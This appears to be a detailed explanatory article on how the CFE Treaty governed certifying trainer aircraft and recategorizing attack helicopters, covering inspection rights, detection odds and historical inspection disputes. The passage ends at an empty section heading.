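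The choice between day 24 and day 54 mattered mainly when the trainers were in the 30-day period on a date for which the owner had to report its holdings, or at one of the treaty's reduction deadlines after 16, 28 and 40 months. An owner that needed to remove the ten trainers from its count to meet the final deadline should have sent its first notice at least 54 days before the end of the 40 months.

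Another state's possible veto was most powerful near the end of the reduction period. If that state raised an ambiguity on the last permitted day, the owner might have had no time left to destroy other aircraft instead. The trainer protocol also has no rule for a certification still in dispute when the 40 months ran out. The owner could have argued that it had done everything required of it in time, while the objecting state could have answered that an incomplete certification did not count.

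### Whether helicopters had the same 40-month limit

A listed trainer still uncertified after the 40 months continued to count as a combat aircraft for as long as its owner kept it in service within the treaty's area.

The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the helicopter protocol has no such cut-off. Article VIII of the treaty partly filled the gap, because its general deadline for reductions also covered attack helicopters. A state that recategorized attack helicopters to eliminate an excess therefore had to finish within 40 months, the same limit as for trainers.

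But this was a deadline for getting under the limits, and it did not end the right to recategorize. According to the US analysis of Article VIII, in the part that opens with *Article VI*, the treaty did not specify how states were to stay within their limits after the reduction period, so they were free to go on using its reduction procedures. The analysis makes no exception for trainers here, but a general comment can hardly override the express time limit in the trainer protocol. A state could therefore recategorize a helicopter ten years after the treaty entered into force, but could no longer reclassify a trainer.

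This later use could matter even if an alliance was below its overall limit, because each state also had its own maximum. At signature, the maximum was 26 attack helicopters for Portugal and 12 for Denmark. A state that had reached its maximum and wanted to buy new attack helicopters had to dispose of some old ones or persuade an ally to give up part of its allowance. If the old ones were multi-purpose helicopters, it could instead remove their guided-weapon equipment, certify them and keep flying them as combat support helicopters. It had to send the same notices as during the reduction period, and the other states again had 30 days to object.

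## What inspectors could examine at the certification site

A team that had given the required 96 hours' notice could have up to nine inspectors and stay at the certification site for two days, or longer if the owner agreed. It could split into three sub-teams to inspect three aircraft at once. If another team was inspecting elsewhere in the same country, or in the same military district of the Soviet Union, only one of the two teams could form three sub-teams, and the other could form two.

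A team's inspectors could come from several states. Section IX of the Protocol on Inspection, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*, repeats this general right for certifications. According to the US analysis in the Federation's collection, the United States could invite inspectors from any of the other 21 parties, but one state had to remain in charge. This could help in inspecting the trainers, which were all Soviet designs that few NATO mechanics can have worked on. An inspector from Poland or Hungary, whose air forces flew some of the same models, would have had a better idea of where to look.

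Each sub-team also needed someone who could speak to the escorts in a language the inspected state had chosen in advance from English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. If the state had chosen only Russian, a team that split into three needed at least three Russian speakers.

### Flashlights, tape measures and cameras

The escort team met the inspectors at the point of entry and examined their equipment in front of them. The general rules in the Federation of American Scientists copy of the protocol allowed inspectors to bring:

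- flashlights, binoculars and passive night vision devices;
- tape measures and magnetic compasses;
- video and still cameras;
- dictaphones and laptop computers;
- any documents they needed for the inspection.

The escorts could impound a listed item only if they found that it could do something inconsistent with the inspection rules. In the US analysis's example, escorts who wanted to keep out a pair of binoculars had to establish that it could do things an ordinary pair could not. For equipment of any other type, the inspectors needed the owner's approval, which the owner could refuse for any reason.

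The negotiators wrote this equipment list for all four kinds of inspection, and it suits counting tanks in a field better than searching an aircraft. It includes binoculars and a compass, which are of little use in a cockpit. It does not include an electrical meter, which could show whether a wire still connected two points, or a borescope, a thin camera for looking into closed spaces. A team could ask to bring either, but the aircraft's owner could refuse.

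The documents were probably as useful as any of the tools. Inspectors could bring the owner's information package and compare its before-and-after photographs with the aircraft.

### What the owner could refuse

| What inspectors could ask for | Trainers | Helicopters | Could the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To enter the cockpit and interior and look around | Yes | Yes | No |
| To check the manufacturer's serial number | Yes | Yes | No |
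| To have access panels removed where parts and wiring had been | Yes | Yes | No |
| To watch a weapon system component being switched on | No | Yes | Yes |

Inspectors could enter the cockpit and interior to "inspect visually". They could look behind a seat and compare what they saw with the photographs, but they had no right to take anything apart or test a circuit. If they wanted to see behind a panel, the escort team had to remove it. This also protected the owner, because the trainers were going back into service and its own mechanics were best placed to refit the panels.

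The escorts had to remove a panel only if it covered a position from which the owner had taken components and wiring under the protocols. They could decline to remove any other panel, even if an inspector suspected that a weapon unit was behind it. The inspector could then ask for an explanation and, if it was unconvincing, record the matter as an ambiguity.

This wording works poorly for certification alone, the route for aircraft that had nothing to remove. Owners had taken nothing out of these aircraft under the protocols, so the rule, read literally, did not oblige escorts to open any panels. This is very unlikely to have been the intention, because owners of trainers had to supply photographs of an armed version of the same type, and showing inspectors where the weapon units would have been was of little use if they could not look there. An owner that relied on the literal reading would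 also have risked an objection from every state that had sent an inspector.

Inspectors had the right to ask for a weapon component to be switched on because a recategorized helicopter kept its guns and unguided rockets. It therefore still had weapon controls and perhaps a sight, and an inspector might not be able to tell by looking whether the sight could also guide a missile. Switching it on might show whether it could. The protocol gives no reason for letting the owner refuse, but the obvious ones are safety and secrecy. A powered-up weapon system is a hazard to people nearby, and its displays may reveal details of its performance.

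The US analysis of the trainer protocol, in the part that begins with *Article XXII*, cites "paragraphs 4 through 6" of Section IX as the source of the inspectors' rights. Paragraph 6, on switching on components, mentions only multi-purpose attack helicopters, so its inclusion was probably a copying error. The analysis of the helicopter protocol in the Federation of American Scientists collection has almost the same sentence, where the reference is correct. The protocol's own rule for later inspections also applies paragraphs 4 to 6 to helicopters but only paragraphs 4 and 5 to trainers.

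For trainers, inspectors had no right even to ask for a demonstration of the equipment. This mostly did not matter, because a trainer without any weapon components had nothing to switch on. But if the owner had kept aiming equipment because it was integral to navigation, a demonstration could have helped inspectors judge whether it still performed any function for a bomb or a missile.

### Photographs and covers

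Inspectors could take photographs and video to record the presence of equipment covered by the treaty, provided they told the escorts beforehand. Their still cameras had to use 35-millimeter film or produce instant prints. They also needed the escorts' permission to photograph or film inside most buildings, including hangars, but not outdoors.

If the escorts' explanation of a detail did not satisfy the inspectors, the rule on ambiguities let them photograph it with an instant camera, even inside a hangar. This was a firmer basis for taking a close-up of an empty bracket than recording the aircraft's presence, which a picture of the whole aircraft does plainly but a close-up does only loosely. The protocol gives no reason for requiring an instant camera, but presumably it allowed both sides to see the picture and put it in the report before the team left.

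Inspectors could use their tape measures to check, for example, whether the fittings left on a wing still matched a missile launcher. One person from each side had to confirm every measurement immediately.

The owner had the right to shroud "individual sensitive items" of equipment, in practice by putting a cover over them. At an ordinary inspection of a base, escorts who did this had to declare whether the cover hid any tanks, aircraft or other listed equipment. That declaration helped inspectors count tanks, but it was no help in a cockpit, where any covered item was obviously too small to be listed equipment.

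The US analysis is not quite consistent on whether owners could shroud items at certifications. In one place it treats the whole group of access rules, including the one on shrouding, as applying only to declared site and challenge inspections. Later it concludes that owners could also shroud items at a certification if this did not conflict with other treaty provisions. The second reading is better, because the shrouding rule does not mention any particular kind of inspection, while several of the rules around it do.

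Owners could not cover the serial number or a position from which they had removed a component, because inspectors had an unconditional right to see both. Whether owners could cover other cockpit equipment was more debatable. On a strict reading of the condition, any cover there reduced the right to inspect the cockpit. That reading seems right, at least for anything large enough to be a weapon control unit. An owner could have argued that hiding one secret radio left the inspectors free to examine everything that mattered, but they could not have known that it was a radio without seeing it. If the two sides could not agree, the inspectors could record an ambiguity, although the escorts could still forbid a photograph by designating the item a "sensitive point".

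The dispute was more likely to arise over a helicopter than over a trainer. Little about a trainer such as the MiG-15U was still secret by 1990, but a converted helicopter might carry modern radios and navigation equipment.

### Why inspectors saw only the result

The US analysis gives no reason why other countries could not inspect the disarming or conversion itself. One likely reason is that an owner could do the work in any workshop, a few aircraft at a time, whenever it had mechanics to spare. Inspectors would have needed access to all of those workshops for weeks or months. Owners may also have wanted secrecy, since inspectors would have seen the intact weapon system and learned how it was taken apart. When an owner used certification alone, there was no disarming or conversion to inspect.

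Inspectors who did have the right to watch reductions seldom used it in full. An official US history in the Federation of American Scientists collection describes staying at a reduction site throughout as impractical and an unnecessary expense. A team typically came at the start to record serial numbers or mark the equipment, and might watch the destruction of one or two items. The same team or another returned at the end to compare the remains with the list. The inspectors were interested in the final result and left questions of technique to the diplomats in Vienna.

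This suggests that certification inspectors lost less than it might seem by not watching the disarming. But reduction teams could examine the equipment before the work began, whereas a certification team first saw each trainer after its owner had disarmed it. To know what the trainer had looked like before, the team depended on photographs the owner had taken, probably of a different aircraft of the same model.

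Watching the removal would also have shown the inspectors which units came out and where they went. This hardly matters for a tank that is cut into pieces, but for a trainer it might have let them mark the removed units and recognize them if they were later found in an aircraft again.

### What a visual check could miss

An inspector looking into an equipment bay can easily see that a box is missing, but it is much harder to see what the remaining boxes do. A computer that helps to navigate and also calculates when to release a bomb looks the same whether or not someone has disabled the bombing function. Inspectors could expect to find such computers because the Federation of American Scientists copy of the trainer protocol contains an exception for navigation equipment.

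Inspectors had a similar problem with wiring. They could see the gap where an owner had cut out a section, but not whether a second cable ran to the same place by another route. They might have found out by testing the connectors at either end with a meter, but they could bring one only if the owner agreed.

If the owner had disabled a hardpoint but not removed it, the inspectors might see a weld or a filled hole but be unable to tell how much work it would take to undo.

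A visual inspection was a good way to establish that a trainer was unarmed at the time, but a worse way to establish how quickly the owner could arm it again. To drop a bomb in the normal way, a pilot needs something to hang it from, a panel to select and release it, and working wires between them. If any of these is missing, the pilot cannot drop the bomb that way, and the cockpit panel is among the easiest things on the aircraft to check. A dishonest owner would have removed everything visible, left as much of the hidden wiring and mountings as possible, and kept the panels in a storeroom, which Section IX gave the inspectors no right to enter.

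The serial numbers, the photographs and the rule on ambiguities made such cheating harder. According to the US analysis, the stamping rule in the helicopter protocol (Federation of American Scientists copy) was meant to make inspection easier. If a trainer's number was on a removable plate, an owner could in principle have moved the plate to another aircraft. Inspectors could not tell from the numbers whether an aircraft was unarmed, but they needed the numbers to be sure which aircraft they had checked.

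Inspectors could use the photographs to know what to look for, and in a large batch they could also compare the aircraft with each other. If 23 trainers had an empty bracket behind the front seat and one had a gray box there, the box needed an explanation. Comparing the aircraft with each other would not have revealed a component that the owner had left in all of them.

The rule on ambiguities made the side that knew what an unfamiliar part was responsible for explaining it. This protection was important because the procedure relied on visual inspection with flashlights.

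### Two hours per aircraft

How much inspectors could examine also depended on the size of the batch. If an owner presented 24 trainers and the inspectors worked two eight-hour days, three sub-teams would have had 48 hours between them (3 × 16), or two hours for each aircraft. If another team in the country was already using three sub-teams, this team could form only two, which would have left 80 minutes for each aircraft. With a batch of 100 aircraft, three sub-teams would have had just under half an hour for each.

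Two hours is a reasonable time for three people to read a serial number, look over the wings and fuselage, sit in both cockpits and compare them with a set of photographs, but opening the panels could cause delays. If each trainer had six relevant panels, and mechanics needed ten minutes to open and close each one, a single crew would need 24 hours for all 24 aircraft. The inspectors had only 16. The escorts had to remove the panels on request, but the protocol did not specify how many mechanics they had to provide or how fast they had to work. An owner that wanted to avoid delays could have opened the panels before the team arrived.

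A team short of time could have examined some of the aircraft more thoroughly than others. Half an hour on each of the 24 would have used 12 of its 48 hours. The remaining 36 would have allowed another four and a half hours on each of eight aircraft chosen at random. If three of the 24 still had a hidden component, the chance that at least one of them was among the eight was

1 − (16 × 15 × 14) / (24 × 23 × 22) ≈ 72 percent.

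If only one aircraft had a hidden component, the chance of finding it was one in three. Both figures assume that a longer look would always have found the component, so they are upper limits for the thorough checks. Even so, an owner would have taken a large risk for three old trainers.

On a two-day visit, inspectors had to give their 24-hour notice of departure by the end of the first day, when they still had about half of the batch to see. If they found something troubling on the second afternoon, they could stay longer only with the owner's agreement.

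### The inspection report

The team wrote its report before leaving the site, in a room that the owner had to provide. It could choose any of the six languages for the report, even if it had worked in another. The escorts then had one hour to add written comments and countersign, unless the two sides agreed on more time. The report had to be factual and follow a standard format, and it contained:

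- the certification site;
- the dates on which the team was there;
- the number and the type, model or version of the aircraft whose certification it had observed;
- the serial numbers it had recorded;
- any confirmed measurements;
- the record of any unresolved ambiguity.

Each side kept a copy of the inspection report. If the aircraft belonged to forces stationed abroad, their government could add comments and keep a copy as well. Nobody could publish information from the inspection without the inspecting state's consent. According to the US analysis, the negotiators gave this control to the inspecting state rather than the inspected state so that it could share its results freely with other parties, especially its allies.

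The protocol did not require the inspectors to say whether the aircraft were unarmed or to list the panels they had asked the escorts to open. Unless the standard format required more, a report listing 24 serial numbers and no ambiguities would have looked the same whether the escorts had opened every panel or none. To find out, a government that had not sent inspectors and was deciding whether to object would have had to ask one that had.

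## Later checks that certified items stayed disarmed

A certification inspection could only establish that an aircraft was disarmed on the day of the visit, and the owner could have put the weapon panels back afterward. Paragraphs 30 and 31 of Section VI of the Protocol on Inspection therefore let inspectors repeat the internal inspection if they found a certified aircraft during a declared site or challenge inspection. The owner could not refuse this, and the right lasted as long as the treaty.

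In the Federation of American Scientists copy, paragraph 31 applied to any trainer of the seven listed models that the escort team declared to be certified as unarmed. If inspectors found a MiG-23U at an air base, the escorts had to let them climb in or accept that it counted as a combat aircraft.

The owner could not avoid a check by parking the trainer in a hardened shelter. Inspectors needed permission to enter the shelter, but escorts who refused had to bring the aircraft outside on request. Time limited the checks more than access did. A team had at most 48 hours at a declared site and 24 hours on a challenge inspection, and it also had to count everything else there, so it would probably have opened only a few of the trainers at a large base.

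The protocols are vague about what followed if inspectors found a weapon control panel reinstalled. The inspectors could record it in their report, and their government could raise it in the Joint Consultative Group, but the 30 days for blocking the certification had long passed. For helicopters, the effect on the count was fairly clear, because a state with both armed and unarmed versions of a type had to declare any helicopter with a listed feature as an attack helicopter. The trainer protocol has no such rule, but a rearmed trainer presumably counted as a combat aircraft again, since the exemption was for unarmed trainers. Its owner could not have certified it again after the 40 months.

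### Helicopters that never had missiles

Paragraph 30 was broader. It covered every helicopter that the escorts declared to be a combat support helicopter if its type "is or has been" on the treaty's list of multi-purpose attack helicopters. It applied even if the owner had never converted the helicopter and it had never carried a guided weapon. For example, a British Wessex that had only carried troops was open to internal inspection because the Wessex was on the list.

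The right to inspect had to depend on a helicopter's type rather than its certification, because states could declare some helicopters as combat support from the beginning without certifying them. If inspectors could have looked inside only certified helicopters, an owner could have hidden armed Mi-8s by declaring them as combat support at the outset. Under paragraph 30, inspectors could enter any Mi-8 that the owner had left out of the count.

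The words "or has been" prevented another evasion by keeping helicopters open to inspection even if the parties took their type off the multi-purpose list. The treaty included procedures for updating its lists of types, according to the part of the US analysis that begins with *Article XXII*. The trainer rule did not need "or has been" because its list was final.

Inspectors could do less inside a helicopter that its owner had never converted. On a literal reading, the escorts did not have to open any panels, just as with certification alone. Inspectors also could not ask to see a weapon component switched on, because that right covered only helicopters that the owner was recategorizing or had recategorized.

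Inspectors might also have had no photographs. Under the Federation of American Scientists text of the helicopter protocol, a state that held only combat support versions of a type never had to send an information package.

### The 100 exempt Mi-24s

Paragraph 30 also applied to the Soviet Union's exempt Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters. According to the US analysis in the Federation of American Scientists collection, inspectors were to check that these remained equipped for reconnaissance, spotting or sampling. This was the reverse of their usual task of checking that equipment was absent.

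The exception did not require the Soviet Union to remove guided-weapon equipment from these helicopters, so an inspector who found missile controls next to the sampling equipment had no clear grounds for complaint. This was a real weakness in the exception because the helicopters were gunships, but the limit of 100 helicopters kept the problem small.

Inspectors at a single base also could not check that limit. To check it, other states had to add up the figures for each unit in the Soviet Union's yearly declaration, which listed the exempt Mi-24s as a separate category.

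### What owners had to keep reporting

Certified trainers and helicopters stayed in the yearly declarations too. Every 15 December, each state had to report how many of these aircraft its units would hold on 1 January, along with each unit's name and peacetime location. Reclassified trainers had their own category. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* and the commentary on data exchange that follows it mention no such category for converted helicopters, which were counted in the total for combat support helicopters. Other states needed the serial numbers from the completion notices to tell which of a unit's Mi-8s had once been attack helicopters.

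The treaty required less reporting on certified trainers than on armed aircraft. If the number of combat aircraft in a unit changed by 10 percent or more, the owner had to notify the other states within five days. This rule did not cover certified trainers, so an owner could move ten of them in January and not report it until December.

The inspection rules had a similar omission. If inspectors found fewer combat aircraft or helicopters at a site than the owner had last declared, the escorts had to tell them where the missing ones were. If enough were missing, the team could go there next. Neither rule mentions reclassified trainers in the Federation of American Scientists copy, although the escorts did have to tell inspectors how many of these were at the site.

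This mattered because an owner could fly rearmed trainers away before inspectors arrived. After inspectors named a site, the owner had up to nine hours to get the inspectors there, or 15 in difficult terrain. That was probably too little time to strip the weapon wiring from ten rearmed trainers, but enough to fly them to another base. Inspectors would have noticed the missing trainers and could have asked why they were gone. But inspectors had no special right to follow the aircraft, and the owner could plausibly answer that training aircraft are often away.

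### The odds of a repeat visit

The treaty limited declared site and challenge inspections by quota. The number each state had to accept was a percentage of its objects of verification, the units and facilities that held treaty-limited equipment. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the number of objects each state had declared by February 1991. The Soviet Union had declared 910, and the table shows what its quotas would have been if that number had stayed the same.

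| Period | Quota, as a share of objects of verification | Soviet inspections, with 910 objects | Maximum share for challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20 percent | 182 | 15 percent |
| Each of the next three years | 10 percent | 91 | 15 percent |
| The following 120 days | 20 percent | 182 | 15 percent |
| Each later year | 15 percent | 136 | 23 percent |

The quota was lowest during the three years of reductions because inspectors were also visiting reduction sites, and those visits did not count against it. Owners were certifying their trainers in the same period. If other states chose units at random, a unit that received certified trainers at the start of the three years had only a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of a quota inspection by the end.

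In the later years, a unit had an 85 percent chance of escaping inspection in any one year. Its chance of at least one visit in five years was

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56 percent.

Units waited nearly seven years on average for an inspection, and about one in five would have gone ten years without one.

This calculation assumes that other states used their whole quota on declared sites and made a new random choice each year, with every unit equally likely to be chosen. Challenge inspections came out of the same quota, so if they took their full 23 percent share, the five-year figure would fall to 46 percent. It would fall further if governments left inspections unused to save money.

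Governments could also have improved on random choice. They knew from the completion notices and yearly declarations which units had certified trainers, so they could have visited those units more often. Or they could have visited every unit once before returning to any of them, which would have covered 75 percent of units in five years and all of them in seven. But under this rotation, an owner could have rearmed its trainers as soon as the inspectors left, knowing that they would not be back for years. Random visits would have missed more units, but owners could not have ruled out an early return.

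Inspectors could also miss a rearmed trainer during a visit. If they had a 50 percent chance of both opening the right aircraft and recognizing the part, the probability of detection was 7.5 percent a year, or about 32 percent over five years.

### SIPRI's more optimistic figures

Koulik and Kokoski reached more reassuring results, largely because they asked a different question. They calculated the chance that random inspections would find at least one violation anywhere in an alliance, whereas the 56 percent above is the chance of a visit to one particular unit. If a share *p* of all objects is in violation and inspectors make *X* visits, their formula gives

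1 − (1 − *p*)ˣ.

If 10 percent of objects were in violation, 20 inspections would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1 percent were in violation, the chance would be 18 percent, and raising it to 87 percent would take 200 inspections.

The same formula applies to rearmed trainers. Suppose the Soviet Union had certified its full 550, kept them in 23 units of about 24 aircraft, and then rearmed them all. With 136 random inspections in a year, inspectors would have had about a 97 percent chance of visiting at least one of these units. If it had rearmed the trainers in only one unit, the chance would have been about 15 percent. The quota therefore strongly deterred large-scale rearming but only weakly deterred rearming a couple of dozen old two-seaters, which was roughly appropriate for a treaty meant to prevent large offensives.

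The 97 percent figure is still too optimistic for trainers, because the formula assumes that inspectors always detect a violation at a site they visit. That assumption is reasonable for 20 excess tanks in a regiment, but less so for a small box behind a cockpit panel.

Koulik and Kokoski also argued that an alliance could not evade inspections by concentrating its cheating at a few sites. To hide a 10 percent excess at 1 percent of its objects, it would have had to keep about ten times the permitted equipment at each, and other means of surveillance would surely have detected that.

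This argument does not work for rearmed trainers, because a base with 24 of them still has the number of aircraft it declared. According to Koulik and Kokoski, the best satellites of the time could identify every kind of treaty-covered weapon standing in the open. But a satellite could not see whether a cockpit had a bomb-release panel. A state could therefore have concentrated its rearmed trainers at one or two bases without making them more conspicuous, and other states would have depended much more on inspectors looking inside the cockpits.

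### Units with only certified aircraft

These odds apply only to units that were objects of verification. Such units had to hold treaty-limited equipment, and a certified trainer was no longer treaty-limited. The US analysis in the Federation of American Scientists collection confirms that the definition excluded units whose only equipment was covered by the treaty but not limited by it. So if a state put 24 certified trainers in a separate unit at a base of their own, other states had no right to a declared site inspection there.

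Inspectors could ask for a challenge inspection, and if the owner agreed, they could open the trainers as usual. If the owner refused, it had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no treaty-limited equipment. For a base full of certified trainers, this assurance was circular. The trainers were outside the limits because they were supposed to be unarmed, and the inspectors wanted to find out whether they still were.

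According to the US analysis, a state that consistently refused challenge inspections could be accused of bad faith, and every state with territory in the treaty's area had to accept at least one a year to act in good faith. But a state could have accepted several elsewhere and refused only the one at the trainer base.

The definition of a "military airfield" seems at first to close this gap. It covers a permanent military complex where at least six combat aircraft or helicopters routinely operate, and those "subject to internal inspection" count toward the six. According to the US analysis, this phrase means reclassified trainers and recategorized helicopters. A base with 24 certified trainers in regular use was therefore a military airfield, which is one of the facilities listed in the definition of an object of verification.

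However, that definition also required the airfield's owner to have reported treaty-limited equipment as permanently or routinely present there. Certified trainers could not meet this condition, although they could make a base a military airfield.

The reference to internal inspection still made a difference at mixed bases. Suppose five certified trainers regularly flew from a base, along with one armed fighter that belonged to a unit elsewhere. The trainers brought the base up to the six aircraft required for a military airfield, and the fighter was the treaty-limited equipment that made the base an object of verification.

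Owners also had to report airfields that held only certified aircraft, because the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required them to give the location of military airfields with any listed equipment, including kinds that did not count toward the limits. Other states therefore knew where the trainers were, even if they could not insist on seeing them.

The gap was probably real, although one sentence in the US commentary suggests otherwise. The discussion of data exchange that follows the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* states that each site reported under this rule would be an object of verification, which, taken literally, includes airfields with only certified aircraft. But that sentence summarizes several kinds of site at once, and it cites the definition that requires treaty-limited equipment. The wording of that definition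 and the detailed analysis of it are better evidence.

It was also narrow for trainers. Air forces use two-seaters to train fighter pilots, so many of the trainers would have been in units that also had armed fighters, and those units were objects of verification. If a regiment with fighters kept its trainers at a separate airfield, inspectors could go there as part of the same inspection. If a unit with only trainers shared a site with an object of verification, it could not close its area to inspectors, because only another object of verification could do that.

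The gap was most likely to matter at a flying school with its own base. The treaty had a separate category for military training establishments, but a school qualified only if it used at least 30 items of treaty-limited equipment, or more than 12 in one equipment category. Certified trainers did not count toward either threshold.

The gap was probably wider for helicopters, because transport regiments with Mi-8s and no attack helicopters were not unusual. Paragraph 30 allowed inspectors to look inside an Mi-8 that had never been armed, but they had no guaranteed access to one in such a regiment. A state could also have used the gap deliberately, since it chose which unit received each converted helicopter after certification.

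The negotiators could have closed the gap by adding equipment "subject to internal inspection" to the definition of an object of verification. At the 15 percent rate, a state with 20 more objects of verification would have had to accept only three more inspections a year. But Koulik and Kokoski describe the formula for the number of inspections as one of the main verification disputes in the negotiations, which may be why nobody extended it to units without treaty-limited equipment.

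## The inspections in practice, and a comparable dispute under New START

States began applying the treaty in July 1992. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, the 22 parties had become 30, and the Soviet trainers belonged to Russia, Ukraine and other new states. No public figure seems to exist for how many trainers or helicopters any state certified, or how many certification inspections took place.

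Government archives must contain the certification numbers, because owners reported them in their completion notices. The published totals either omit certifications or combine them with other reductions.

### A table with no row for certification

The fullest account of the inspections is Harahan and Kuhn's official history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, the US body that sent inspectors abroad and escorted foreign teams at American bases. The table below gives the history's count of American inspections, taken from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text. The figures for 1993 to 1995 cover years ending in mid-November.

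| Period | Declared site | Challenge | Reduction | Americans on other states' teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 1992 | 43 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 58 |
| 1993 | 16 | 2 | 49 | 86 | 153 |
| 1994 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 89 | 153 |
| 1995 | 14 | 1 | 41 | 50 | 106 |
| November 1995 to March 1996 | 31 | 7 | None | 56 | 94 |

The four categories add up to the total in every period, leaving no certification inspections uncategorized. Either American teams led none, or the agency counted them under another heading. It may well have counted them as reduction inspections, since the Federation of American Scientists copy of the history describes the two kinds as similar in several ways. Americans could also have attended certifications as guests on allied teams.

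The history is not entirely consistent in how it categorizes inspections. Its table lists 12 declared site inspections and 5 challenge inspections for 1994, but the chapter section *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, gives 14 and 3. The table's lack of a row for certification inspections is therefore weak evidence that Americans never inspected a certification.

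NATO's records had a different gap, because its inspection database, VERITY, covered only inspections by Western states until June 1994, when most of the other parties agreed to use it too. It was the Eastern states that flew the listed trainers, and they also inspected each other in those years. If a Hungarian team had inspected disarmed trainers in Slovakia in 1993, VERITY might have had no record of the visit.

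### Why the totals cannot fill the gap

By November 1995, when the 40 months for reductions ended, the parties had reduced more than 2,200 combat aircraft and 370 attack helicopters, according to the history's chapter in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*. Those figures include everything that states destroyed, converted, decommissioned, reclassified or put on static display. They therefore set an upper limit on the number of certified items but don't show how far below it the true number was.

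Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, gives lower totals of 2,096 combat aircraft and 249 attack helicopters. The history's figures for tanks, armored vehicles, artillery and aircraft are all 5 to 7 percent higher than Wallner's, but its figure for helicopters is almost 50 percent higher. A slightly broader count across all categories would still leave about 100 helicopters unexplained. These could be recategorized helicopters that Wallner's total left out, but they could also be decommissioned ones, so the gap is at most a clue.

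Changes in each state's holdings are no better a guide. Between July 1992 and November 1995, Russia's declared combat aircraft fell from 4,624 to 2,986 and Ukraine's from 1,648 to 1,008. Their combined holdings fell by 2,278, more than Wallner counts as reduced by all 30 states. Many aircraft must have left the count in other ways, for example by moving east of the Urals.

National data on combat support helicopters have the same problem. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings* (2014) shows the British total falling from 131 to 97 in a single year. The ministry attributed the fall to the removal of Puma helicopters for an upgrade and the ongoing transfer of Merlins to the Royal Navy, whose aircraft the treaty did not cover. Converting 30 attack helicopters would have raised a state's total by about as much, and an outsider could not have identified the cause from the totals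 alone.

A dispute over one certification might not appear in public reports on compliance either. In its review for 2010, the US government declined to certify that Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were complying with the treaty. It did not withhold a finding of compliance from any state over minor technical problems, and a dispute about one trainer aircraft's wiring could have been such a problem.

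### Disputes over access and over equipment

Inspections of all kinds led to few formal disputes. The Federation of American Scientists copy of the history records more than 2,500 inspections by November 1995, with disputes in fewer than 50. Wallner counted 2,351 inspections and found no serious signs of treaty violations apart from isolated cases, although fighting had kept inspectors out of parts of the Caucasus.

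This is good evidence that the parties cooperated, but it provides little information about hidden weapon components because most of these inspectors were counting large objects.

American teams had much more trouble over access than over the equipment. During the three reduction years, they declared seven ambiguities in 51 declared site and challenge inspections and four on 110 reduction missions, according to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the chapter on those years.

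All seven disputes over access were about which areas of a military site the inspectors could enter. Belarus and Ukraine both argued that the inspected state alone decided where the boundaries lay. In May 1993, Ukrainian escorts kept a team away from three of the four battalions of a brigade it had come to inspect.

The case most relevant to aircraft took place in March 1995 at the 10th Aviation Base in Stryy, Ukraine. The Americans wanted to enter a storage area inside the base's outermost fence. Their escorts refused because the official site diagram ended at an inner fence. A country that had kept the panels from its disarmed trainers could have stored them in such a place, though nothing suggests that Ukraine was hiding weapon parts there.

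### The ambulances at Hohenfels and Livorno

The closest parallel in the history to a certified aircraft is the American ambulance built on the chassis of the M-113 armored personnel carrier. The M-113 counted under the treaty, but the United States considered the ambulance to be outside it. As with a combat support helicopter, the differences between the two versions were mostly on the inside.

In June 1993, Ukrainian inspectors found some of these ambulances at the US training center in Hohenfels, Germany. Their American escort would not let them look inside, saying that the treaty did not cover ambulances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Multinational Teams*, another part of the history, records that the inspectors said they could not confirm that the vehicles were not ordinary M-113s.

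A year later, Hungarian inspectors visited an American depot in Livorno, Italy, where technicians had accidentally left the ambulances' doors open. The inspectors saw that nobody had yet modified the interiors. The site commander showed them papers proving that the conversion kits were on order, and the inspectors left the matter out of their report.

The escort's legal argument at Hohenfels was circular. It held that the inspectors could not look inside the vehicles because the treaty did not cover them, but whether the treaty covered them depended on what was inside. The Livorno visit showed that the Ukrainians' doubt was reasonable in principle, since a vehicle that its owner called an ambulance could still have the interior of a troop carrier. The American explanation at Livorno was innocent and probably true, but it was needed only because an open door had let the inspectors see inside.

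The right to an internal inspection ruled out the Hohenfels argument for certified trainers and combat support helicopters.

### When the photographs did not match

Reduction inspectors found that individual armored vehicles could differ from the photographs of their model, as individual trainers might have.

In November 1993, technicians in Trencin, Slovakia, presented 38 OT-62 personnel carriers for destruction, and ten had no gun turret. The Slovak escort explained that only one version of the OT-62 had a turret. The American team leader answered that the photograph Slovakia had exchanged under the treaty showed a turret, and declared an ambiguity. The Joint Consultative Group later settled the matter by approving a new entry, "OT-62, without turret".

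Two months earlier at the same site, another American team had noticed six OT-64 carriers that lacked the turrets shown in their photographs. The Czech escorts said that technicians had removed the turrets before the treaty was signed, to use them in modifying other vehicles.

In both cases the escorts were probably right, and the photographs did not represent the vehicles well. A missing turret is easier to interpret than an unexpected box in a MiG-23U.

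Inspectors sometimes relied on documents to settle such questions. In March 1993, Hungary presented 18 old T-34 tanks without breech blocks, the parts that close the rear of the gun barrel. The escorts produced records showing that 86 breech blocks had been destroyed at an ironworks in 1989, before the treaty existed, and the American team leader accepted the records. A state certifying a trainer aircraft that it had stripped years before could have offered similar records, although the protocol did not require them.

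Declaring an ambiguity could also change how a country presented its equipment without stopping the reductions. The first ambiguity an American declared at a reduction concerned 43 T-55 tanks in Dabrowa Gornicza, Poland, in October 1992. The Poles had taken the tanks apart and stacked the pieces, so inspectors could not tell whether they came from complete tanks or were spare parts. The team recorded its objection, stayed for three days and confirmed that the Poles had destroyed all 43. Later that year, Poland began presenting its tanks assembled.

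### Inspectors from the other side

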